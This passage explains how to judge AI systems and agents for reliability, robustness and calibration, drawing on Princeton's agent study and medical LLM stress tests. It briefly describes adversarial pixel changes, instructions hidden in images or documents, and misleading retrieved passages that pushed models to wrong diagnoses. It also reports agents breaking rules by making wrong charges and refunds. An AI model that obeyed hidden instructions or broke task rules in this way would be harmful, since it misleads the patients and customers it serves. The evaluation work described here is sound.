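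*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in no runs. Over five runs, about 91% of the erratic agent's tasks fall in the middle group, compared with none of the steady agent's. As with the two X-ray systems, an operator can plan around the steady agent's failures but not the erratic one's.

The erratic agent has one advantage, which is that majority voting makes it more accurate. If someone runs it five times on each task and takes the majority result, it will be right about 68% of the time, and with 101 runs about 98%. The steady agent stays at 60% however many times it runs. Majority voting therefore suits a system that only gives opinions, provided its errors are independent from run to run. It works badly for an agent that pays the refund during its first run, before any vote can be taken.

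### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. From GAIA they took 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customers who want an airline to change bookings or pay refunds. Cuadron and colleagues had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

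Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they ran on default settings. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls, with a probability of 0.2 per call. They also renamed data fields and changed the formats of dates and times. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and used GPT-4o to check the record of the run for broken rules.

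They used these runs to calculate twelve measures across four dimensions, with each measure scaled so that 1 is best. The ranges below come from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard of the results.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2*p* − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
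| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the average relative spread in cost, time and calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
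| Robustness | Paraphrase | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², with the result 1 or 0 | 0.43–0.84 |
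| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Severity | 1 − average severity of the violations in tasks that had any | 0.39–0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency weights outcomes, actions and resources equally. Predictability uses only the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. The safety score is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a good average.

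The preprint miscalculated outcome consistency, which affects comparisons between these figures and older ones. The old formula, which appears on Princeton's *Methodology* page, overstated the spread of five results by a quarter. This made the score negative for any task without a unanimous result, and the software raised negative scores to zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times. Several readers noticed the error, and the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning uses the corrected formula. The researchers also found that their agents could access GAIA's answers in a file and in copies online, and they blocked access to both before the final runs.

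### What the study found

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over 24 months of model releases. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Models from all three companies scored similarly. The overall score rose slowly partly because it includes three robustness measures, two of which were already close to 1 for most models and had little room to improve.

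Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to check what they did. They also used unpredictable amounts of time and money, especially on GAIA's harder questions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more between runs. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability again improved more slowly than their accuracy.

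Most agents handled timeouts and changed data formats well but were more sensitive to reworded instructions. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because a slight misreading can start a completely different web search.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. An agent's confidence may therefore reflect that it fails about one task in five without showing which one. The most accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard is right 80% of the time but has a discrimination score of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident to some degree. For most of them, setting aside the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than setting aside answers at random.

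Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the dashboard ten of the 15 agents have a severity score of 0.50 or less, which means their average violation was at least as severe as one the judge rated "medium".

### How much weight the scores can bear

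Neither benchmark involves medicine or machinery. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, one task more or less changes accuracy by almost 4 percentage points. The researchers also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A scaffold that double-checked its work might produce a different ranking. Some of the variation on GAIA may also come from web pages, which can change between runs.

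The number of runs also affects the score. With five runs, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, and an erratic agent will sometimes get five identical results by luck. The agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would average about 0.23 in such a test instead of its true 0.04, and an agent with a 50% chance would average 0.20 instead of zero. The published figures for outcome consistency are therefore probably somewhat too high.

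The fault test looks easier than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments ran that way, the agent had to deal with a lasting fault in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which would help explain why so many models scored close to 1.

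Some paraphrases may have changed the task as well as the wording. In one published example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them.

A review of the preprint on PREreview, a site for open reviews, adds that a language model judging the severity of harm has its own reliability problem. It also objects to relying on agents' self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply to the second point in their paper that ordinary customers of the leading models cannot see the models' internal probabilities, so asking the agent is the method most of them can use. Errors in the answer keys can also distort the confidence scores, because an agent that is right but marked wrong looks overconfident. Calibration improved noticeably once the researchers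 dropped the 24 faulty tasks.

Equal weighting is the easiest of these choices to criticise. A bank would care more about a wrong payment than a fluctuating computing bill, and if several measures rise and fall together, the average counts the same quality more than once. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts the Princeton measures but keeps them separate and sets a minimum for each before testing starts. This approach is better for a purchasing contract because a high score for robustness to faults cannot make up for inconsistent decisions.

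Princeton's dashboard also lacks recent models. In late November 2026, its newest model dated from May, and its results did not cover Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. The results are therefore weak evidence about the most capable systems now on sale.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

A model that is always right is also always consistent, so some people expect reliability to improve on its own as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but argue that current models are far from it and that two equally accurate but imperfect models can fail in very different ways. The formula for outcome consistency partly supports both views. An agent with the same chance of success on every task scores 0.04 when that chance is 60%, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Very high accuracy therefore does bring consistency, and on the dashboard the four most accurate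 agents are also the four most reliable overall.

The disagreement is then about how high accuracy has to be. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, puts the accuracy needed for unsupervised work in high-stakes settings between 99.9% and 99.999%. A hospital that reads 40 X-rays a day would have a mistake every two or three days at 99% accuracy, one every 25 days at 99.9%, and one in almost seven years at 99.999%.

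They do not think agents based on language models are on course for that range, though they concede they could be wrong. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they reject a straight-line extension of their trend, which would bring agents to full reliability in three years. This expectation is a judgement, not a result of the study, but it fits experience in other kinds of engineering, where the last few failures are often the hardest to find.

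Another objection is that variety can be useful. A brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be consistent but useless, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further, arguing against deterministic inference in general. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can weight the measures to suit the application or leave some out. This works if the buyer decides before seeing the scores. A hospital could reasonably let an agent search a patient's records in any order but require the same records to lead to the same recommendation. When several runs give different answers about a patient, that can itself be a warning that the case is uncertain.

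### Consistently wrong

High consistency can also hide a serious fault. The X-ray system that misses every collapsed lung in patients with chest implants would give the same wrong answer in all five runs and score a perfect 1 on those images. Rerunning it would only make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. The least accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard is right 16.7% of the time, yet its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten other agents.

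A high score does not always mean the answers were the same. The formula depends only on whether each run succeeded, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers to one question also scores 1. A buyer who wants the same case to get the same answer should compare the answers themselves and report their accuracy as well.

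## How performance holds up on degraded and unfamiliar inputs

A system that gives the same answer every time it receives a particular X-ray may give a different one if the patient moves during the exposure. A buyer therefore has to ask what the system is robust to. *Robust machine learning* (An, Zhao and Du, 2026), an editorial introducing four studies, argues that developers should define robustness against concrete challenges. One of the studies compared programs that detect hidden messages in images. Programs that seemed to perform well on clean images differed markedly in performance once the researchers compressed, resized or cropped the images.

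### Eight meanings of one word

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 publications and found eight concepts of robustness. Four of them arise while developers are building a model, and a buyer sees only their effects. One is label noise, which means unreliable labels in the training data, as when two radiologists disagree about whether a lung has collapsed. Another is imbalanced data, which contain too few examples of one outcome. The other two concern the choice of features (the measurements a model relies on) and the way developers set up and train the model.

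The other four concepts are altered inputs, missing data, distribution shift and deliberate attack. Balendran and colleagues assign altered inputs and missing data to the data-collection stage, but both also happen to new patients after installation. In use, a buyer should expect problems like these:

- **Noise and blur.** A patient who moves can blur the thin line that marks the edge of a collapsed lung.
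- **Missing data.** A program that predicts sepsis may need a blood result that the laboratory has not returned. The gap can itself carry information, because doctors order some tests only when they are worried.
- **Distribution shift.** A model built on planned admissions may have to assess trauma patients.
- **Harmless rewording.** One patient reports "shortness of breath" and another says "I can't catch my breath". This is an altered input in the form of text.
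- **Deliberate attack.** Someone changes an input in order to change the answer.

Researchers have not studied all kinds of degraded and unfamiliar inputs equally. Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and concept, and 27% of them concerned altered inputs. They found only one study of attacks on clinical notes. Their search ended in March 2023, so it missed nearly all the work on medical chatbots.

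### How to run a stress test

A stress test starts from the operating envelope. The ISO/IEC draft on neural networks requires engineers to specify and justify the type, variability and intensity of each stress that can occur within that envelope. They can identify these stresses from a description of the setting, or from failures and unusual inputs they have already collected. The draft also requires them to set the pass mark before they see the results.

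Suppose a hospital finds that motion blur is the most common defect in its chest X-rays. It grades blur from 0 to 5, where 5 is the worst image that its staff would accept without repeating the exposure. It takes 200 X-rays of confirmed collapsed lungs and makes five blurred copies of each, so that every level contains the same patients. A radiologist confirms that the collapse is still visible in the copies and that the artificial blur looks like the real thing. The hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, and it tests two products:

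| Blur level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, sensitivity | 96% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 84% | 81% | 88.5% |
| Product B, sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% | 51% | 88.5% |

A's results decline gradually and steadily, while B's stay flat up to level 4 and then drop sharply. A falls below the requirement after level 2, but the exact point is uncertain because, with 200 images, an observed 90% could mean a true figure anywhere from about 85% to 93%. B meets the requirement up to level 4, and the hospital would need to test levels between 4 and 5 to find where B stops meeting it.

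B is the better product if the hospital can reliably reject level 5 images. If it can't, A is safer on the worst images, and its gradual decline gives staff a chance to notice that image quality is becoming a problem. The hospital should run the same test on healthy patients, since blur could also produce false alarms.

A minimum level of performance is a better test of robustness than the size of the drop in performance, which the draft would use. If only the drop counted, a product that falls from 85% to 80% could pass while one that falls from 99% to 91% fails, even though only the second meets the hospital's requirement throughout.

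A system might cope with blur and low contrast separately but fail when an image has both. Four stresses such as these, at six levels each, make 1,296 combinations, so the hospital would have to choose the ones that tend to occur together. The draft also recommends rechecking the results after the system is installed on new hardware, where rounding may differ.

### Ratios, averages and worst cases

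The ratio of stressed to normal accuracy, which Princeton uses to score agents, can mislead when normal accuracy is low. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 1,273 questions from US medical licensing exams, then challenged their answers with follow-up messages. When the messages described unusual presentations or limitations of the correct answer, the accuracy of MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, fell from 64.2% to 61.0%, a ratio of 0.95. GPT-4.1 fell from 92.5% to 72.4%, a ratio of 0.78, but it was still more accurate after the challenge than MedGemma was before it. The program that clears every patient of a collapsed lung would have a perfect ratio at any level of blur. A supplier that reports a ratio should therefore also report both accuracies.

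Averaging over several stresses also hides differences in models' worst results. Manczak and colleagues used four types of misleading context in their follow-up messages. GPT-4.1 averaged 61.7% across the four types and MedGemma 27B averaged 56.9%, but their worst results were 47.8% and 27.6%, respectively.

An average estimates how many mistakes to expect if each stress is weighted by how often it occurs. Worst-group performance shows which patients the mistakes affect. The X-ray system that fails on every patient with a chest implant has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. A buyer can calculate worst-group accuracy only for groups that someone has thought to record.

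Worst-case performance is stricter, because the system must get a case right under every permitted change for it to count as a success. Suppose a system is right on 90% of patients under each of three stresses. Its worst-case accuracy is 90% if it gets the same patients wrong each time, but 70% if it gets a completely different 10% of patients wrong under each stress.

Worst-case performance matters most when someone is trying to make a system fail. A simple program might add up 10,000 pixel values, each weighted +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 1 (√10,000 × 0.01). An attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel in the harmful direction and move the score by 100. The altered image may look the same to a doctor, and a system that passed a noise test could still fail on it. Attackers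 can also hide instructions to a language model in an image or document.

Balendran and colleagues consider such attacks something that developers and testers carry out, not something that clinics encounter. That view is reasonable for software that only receives images from the hospital's own machines, but less reassuring for a service that accepts uploads from the public, or where someone could profit from a false diagnosis.

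### Ignoring some changes and responding to others

A good system should keep its diagnosis if a written case is edited to say "can't catch my breath" instead of "shortness of breath". It should reconsider if the edit adds that the symptom began minutes after a doctor put a needle into the patient's chest, which makes a collapsed lung much more likely. A system that ignored both edits would get full marks on a stability test that only counts unchanged answers.

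The ISO/IEC draft allows either expectation, as long as the testers specify it in enough detail. Its example of a justified change comes from software that classifies the mood of a text. If someone adds a positive phrase, the software's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by much.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested five models by inserting repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text that added no diagnostic information. Across the models, between 8.3% and 31.7% of the diagnoses changed, though some might have changed on a rerun with no edits.

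The effect on accuracy depends on the kind of edit. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) tests small models on three datasets. Replacing professional terms with everyday wording left GPT-4.1-Nano's accuracy at 66.0%, while inserting false content reduced it to 58.0%. The size of that drop is uncertain because the model's confidence intervals before and after the insertion overlap (60.5–71.1% and 52.3–63.4%), although the paper describes them as separate.

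The timing of misleading information also matters. When Manczak and colleagues put a wrong suggestion into the original question, GPT-4.1's average accuracy barely changed. Accuracy fell much further when they waited until each model had answered, then sent it a passage, presented as a result from a knowledge base, that supported a plausible wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 91.2% to 13.5%, and GPT-4.1 from 92.5% to 47.8%. Merely asking Claude Sonnet 4 to check its assumptions lowered its accuracy to 69.6%. Most of the researchers work at Dynamo AI, which sells AI products, but they have published their data and code.

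*Edits that should change the answer.* *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,383 pairs of nearly identical cases. The second case in each pair has different decisive evidence, which changes the correct diagnosis. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) has 217 such pairs in maternal and child health, all written by clinicians.

| Test | Model | Right on the first case | Right on both cases |
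|---|---|---|---|
| MedEinst | GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% |
| MedEinst | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% |
| MedEinst | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% |
| MamaBench | GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% |
| MamaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% |

Scores on MedEinst are low partly because Chen and colleagues selected cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely. When GPT-5 got the first case right, it repeated that diagnosis on the second case 52% of the time, gave the new correct diagnosis 29% of the time, and gave some other answer 19% of the time. Chen and colleagues call the share of repeated diagnoses the bias trap rate, and conclude that stronger models are more prone to sticking with a first impression.

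The paper's results table gives reason to doubt this. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a lower trap rate than GPT-5 (37%), but it was right on only 15% of first cases and 3% of pairs. As with the ratios above, its low starting accuracy makes the comparison unfair. GPT-5 had the best score on complete pairs of any model tested without extra software.

Adewuyi and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which counts any wrong answer on the second case. They interpret their results as a failure to abandon the first diagnosis. But one version of GPT-4o got 64% of the second cases right both when it had got the first case right (107 of 167) and when it had got it wrong (32 of 50). This is what one would expect if the second cases were just somewhat harder. The errors are still serious, since a doctor would have received a wrong diagnosis, but they don't show that the model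 was sticking to its first diagnosis.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, replaced the image in each of 40 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions with one that made a different answer correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. They also removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without them. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, against 20% for guessing, so it was probably relying on patterns in the questions or on memorised answers. GPT-4o got 3.4%, mostly because it sensibly refused to answer.

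A system can also pass a stability test because it has little ability to lose. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested seven models on 40 cases for each of six kinds of stress. In one set, the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings, as when someone denied drinking despite laboratory signs of alcohol damage. On these cases, GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its initially correct answers, while a compressed version of the open model Qwen abandoned only 5%. By that measure alone, the compressed model would look safer. But when cases included added redundant detail, its score for extracting relevant information fell by 60%, while GPT-5's fell by about 2%.

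GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest models in these studies, and both companies have since released others. Some studies use much older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports tests of GPT-3.5 and BioBERT, an older medical language model. Changes in sentence structure reduced their accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%. The error rate rose from 1–2% to 5–6%, though the paper calls the drop in accuracy slight.

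### Whether the tests resemble medical practice

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published up to September 2025 to assess whether a practising clinician could plausibly put each test question to the system in routine work. Only 11 studies met this standard, while three mixed plausible and implausible tests. Of the other 19 studies, 15 relied on deception, such as asking a model to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used inputs that no clinic would produce, such as notes with key words replaced by the token "[MASK]", and one swapped a patient's basic attributes, such as sex, without a clinical reason.

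Involving medical experts did not guarantee realism, since only eight of the 19 studies that did so were plausible. Nearly all the studies tested isolated questions, whereas a real diagnosis develops over days as results arrive.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Chang and colleagues put a 2024 study of whether small talk distracts ChatGPT in the deception group, although patients often make small talk. They acknowledge that adversarial tests are useful for finding technical weaknesses. However, these tests can't show how often those weaknesses will cause errors in a clinic. A purchaser comparing products for everyday use should give more weight to the plausible tests, and whoever is responsible for security should look at the adversarial ones.

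Realistic pairs of cases are also hard to produce automatically. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six language models had to make a small, medically plausible change to a question so that a specified alternative answer became correct. They succeeded in 228 of 900 attempts. Often the change was plausible but too weak to change the correct answer, so a system that kept its original diagnosis would have been right. Chen and colleagues also used language models to write their pairs, but four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 and approved 96% of them.

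### What a formal proof can guarantee

A stress test covers only the inputs someone tries, whereas formal methods use mathematics to cover every input within a defined region. CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, the planned European version of an international standard, deals with how to select and apply these methods to neural networks.

Take a program with two inputs, *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, that reports a collapsed lung whenever 3*a* − 2*b* is above zero. Its score here is 1. If each input may change by up to *ε*, the lowest possible score is

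> 3(0.6 − *ε*) − 2(0.4 + *ε*) = 1 − 5*ε*

This stays above zero as long as *ε* is less than 0.2, so no combination of smaller changes can alter the answer, and nobody has to test them one by one. For a real network, the proof software has to calculate such ranges at every layer. It usually makes them wider than necessary to keep the calculation manageable, so it may fail to prove a true claim. According to the ISO/IEC draft, statistical tests can search a much wider range of inputs than proofs can and find failures, but they cannot guarantee that none remain.

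The guarantee applies to a small region around one image, so the next patient's image needs its own proof. Shifting an X-ray sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values by more than the proof allows, even though a doctor would see no difference. Engineers also have to describe the permitted changes in advance, so the proof does not cover a new type of implant or a scanner fault that nobody foresaw.

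A proof can also guarantee a wrong answer, such as the X-ray system's misses in patients with implants. Proofs are more promising for a controller that takes a few sensor readings, where engineers can define the whole safe range and check the output against it.

### Training for difficult inputs

Developers often try to make a model more robust through data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training examples. They might blur, rotate or darken X-rays while keeping the original labels. This teaches the model to ignore those changes. But if the blur is so strong that it removes the line at the edge of the lung, and the image is still labeled "collapsed", the model can learn to guess from something else in the image.

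Augmentation also covers only the changes that developers think of. To find out whether the benefit extends further, they can leave one type of change out of training and test the model on it. If a model trained on blurred images improves on blur but not on low contrast, its developers can claim robustness only to blur.

Real data from more hospitals, machines and patients can include variations that nobody would think to simulate. But more data from the right field does not always help. Shen and colleagues compared an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a version given extra medical training. When patients contradicted the clinical findings, the original model abandoned 27% of its correct answers and the medical version abandoned 50% (14 of 28). The comparison covers one small model and a few dozen cases, so it doesn't show that medical training is generally harmful. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual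 test of health models, also found that specialised medical models performed poorly on unfamiliar medical information, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did best.

Other developers change the software around the model rather than the model itself. Adewuyi and colleagues found that an ordinary search tool tended to retrieve the same reference text for both cases in a pair because their wording was similar. They built a tool that searches separately for details the first results don't cover, and added instructions on how to reason about the case. With both changes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.0% of pairs right instead of 60.8%, or about nine more pairs out of 217. They wrote the instructions after analysing 113 earlier failures. If those failures came from the same test, the gain on new cases could be smaller.

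Chen and colleagues' software raised another open model's score on complete pairs from 11.9% to 24.2%, but the model still failed on about three pairs out of four.

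## Whether errors can be seen coming

More training data and better search tools reduce errors but don't eliminate them, so a hospital also needs to know whether it can anticipate the remaining errors. "Predictable failure" can refer to three different abilities, each of which supports a different safeguard.

If the software reports low confidence on the cases it gets wrong, the hospital can automatically send those cases to a radiologist. Once somebody has found that the software gets a certain kind of case wrong, such as patients with chest implants, staff can keep those cases away from it even when it reports high confidence. Engineers may also know what form a failure will take without knowing when it will happen. For example, a program that writes reports might sometimes put "left" for "right". Engineers can add a check that compares the side in each report with the side in the doctor's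 request.

Tests can reveal such forms of failure. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that the models' accuracy was close to the maximum, and that their errors clustered in questions on topics where the science is still changing and in questions that required Bayesian reasoning, which uses new evidence to update the probability of a disease. A developer could hand the Bayesian calculations to a conventional program. Asking a second model would be a weaker check, because different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

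### Measuring a confidence score

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

> ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

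| Stated confidence | Answers | Actually right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 600 | 95% | 3 points | 1.8 |
| 85% | 300 | 75% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 100 | 65% | 5 points | 0.5 |

The last column adds up to 5.3 points, so the ECE is 0.053. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, though a doctor would worry more about overconfidence. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. If half the answers in a group have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 80% confidence and are right 90% of the time, the errors cancel out and the group shows no gap.

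The Brier score, which needs no groups, is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, except on Princeton's dashboard, which subtracts the score from 1. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Overstating confidence makes the score worse on average. If a system is right 80% of the time, reporting 80% confidence gives an average of 0.16, while reporting 100% gives 0.20.

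Testers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. This measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

Suppose two programs each read 950 of 1,000 X-rays correctly. The first reports 95% confidence in every answer. The second reports 98.75% confidence on 800 scans, of which it gets 790 right, and 80% on the other 200, of which it gets 160 right.

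| | Flat score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated, but only the two-level score helps a hospital choose which scans to check.

A model can also rank cases well but give inaccurate probabilities. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared ways of predicting who would screen positive for depression. Two conventional statistical models ranked about 2,200 test cases almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.844 and 0.846, but their Brier scores were 0.174 and 0.129. The calibration figures for the model with the higher (worse) Brier score imply that students it gave a 50% chance of screening positive had about a 20% chance. A clinic could use either model to choose the 100 students at highest risk to call, but it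 couldn't rely on the worse-calibrated one to tell a student the actual risk. Engineers can often repair poor calibration by converting the stated percentages into more accurate ones, but this doesn't help with a flat score, which doesn't rank the cases.

### Referring the least confident cases

Suppose the hospital refers the least confident scans to a radiologist and accepts the software's answer on the rest. A risk–coverage curve shows the error rate among the accepted answers at each level of coverage. These are some points on the curves for the two programs:

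| Scans referred | Coverage | Errors left, flat score | Errors left, two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| 100 | 90% | 45 (5%) | 30 (3.3%) |
| 200 | 80% | 40 (5%) | 10 (1.25%) |
| 400 | 60% | 30 (5%) | 7 or 8 (1.25%) |

With the flat score, the hospital can only choose scans at random. Referring 200 catches 10 errors and leaves 40 among the other 800, so the error rate stays at 5%. With the two-level score, the same 200 referrals catch 40 errors and leave 10. Referring more than 200 doesn't lower the rate further, because the score doesn't rank the scans within the upper group.

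Referrals add work and delay. If a radiologist needs three minutes per scan, 200 referrals take ten hours. The radiologist reads five scans for each error caught with the two-level score and 20 with the flat one. If each referred patient waits two hours longer for a result, the average delay over all 1,000 patients is only 24 minutes, but all of the delay falls on the 200 referred patients, who may include some of the sickest.

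The 1.25% covers only the accepted answers, so the error rate for all patients also depends on the radiologist. If the radiologist gets 2% of the referred scans wrong, that adds four errors, for a total of 14 in 1,000. If those scans are hard for people too and the radiologist gets 10% wrong, the total is 30. A hospital should also look at what kind of errors remain, because ten missed collapsed lungs among the accepted answers would be much more dangerous than ten false alarms.

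### Asking a language model how sure it is

Many users of language models see no confidence score unless they ask for one. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked them to rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer.

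| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more between specialties than between models. The average expected calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. A public health department that saw only an overall figure would miss this.

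Part of each figure may be due to chance, since Boie and colleagues calculated the ECE on only 100 questions at a time. If a perfectly calibrated model were right about 90% of the time and its 100 answers fell evenly into five groups, random variation alone would produce an ECE of around 0.05. The best two models may therefore be better calibrated than they look.

Good calibration on average doesn't mean the model's confidence is useful for finding errors. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found almost no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. For ChatGPT-5 the correlation was −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though the test was small enough to miss a weak positive link. The two results are compatible because a model that is right about 90% of the time and gives roughly 90% confidence for every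 answer would do well in the first study and badly in the second, like the program with the flat score. Princeton's tests of agents also found that calibration had improved more than discrimination.

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models explained radiology reports to patients and rated their own confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 on 61.5% of its errors that were serious enough to threaten safety, GPT-4o mini on 93.8% and Grok on 100%. A rule that sent only answers rated below 8 for review would have missed most of these errors. Judging how well the ratings distinguished errors from correct answers would also require the share of correct answers rated 8 or higher.

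**Running the model again.** Another way to look for doubt is to repeat the question and see whether the model behaves the same way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 200 questions. For three of the four, agents that varied less between runs tended to be more accurate, even after allowing for question difficulty. The paper defines a hard question as one on which the models' average score was below 40%, so most results in that group were bound to be wrong, including 52 of the 61 consistent ones. Under a more lenient scoring rule, consistent agents did at least as well as inconsistent ones on hard questions too.

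In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using the numbers inside the model just before it began to answer. By using such predictions to send each maths problem to a suitable model, they matched their best model's accuracy on one test at 70% lower cost.

The classifier's forecasts got worse when GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, switched from low to high reasoning effort. The model's accuracy on maths tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64, possibly because longer reasoning fixes the obvious failures and leaves the obscure ones. A more flexible classifier still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the useful information remained. To use this method, a hospital would need access to the model's internal numbers, and commercial services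 rarely allow this.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose a hospital wants this to happen for 95% of patients. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The hospital collects 999 scans with confirmed diagnoses. The developers must not have used them in training, and they should come from the same kinds of patient and machine as future scans.
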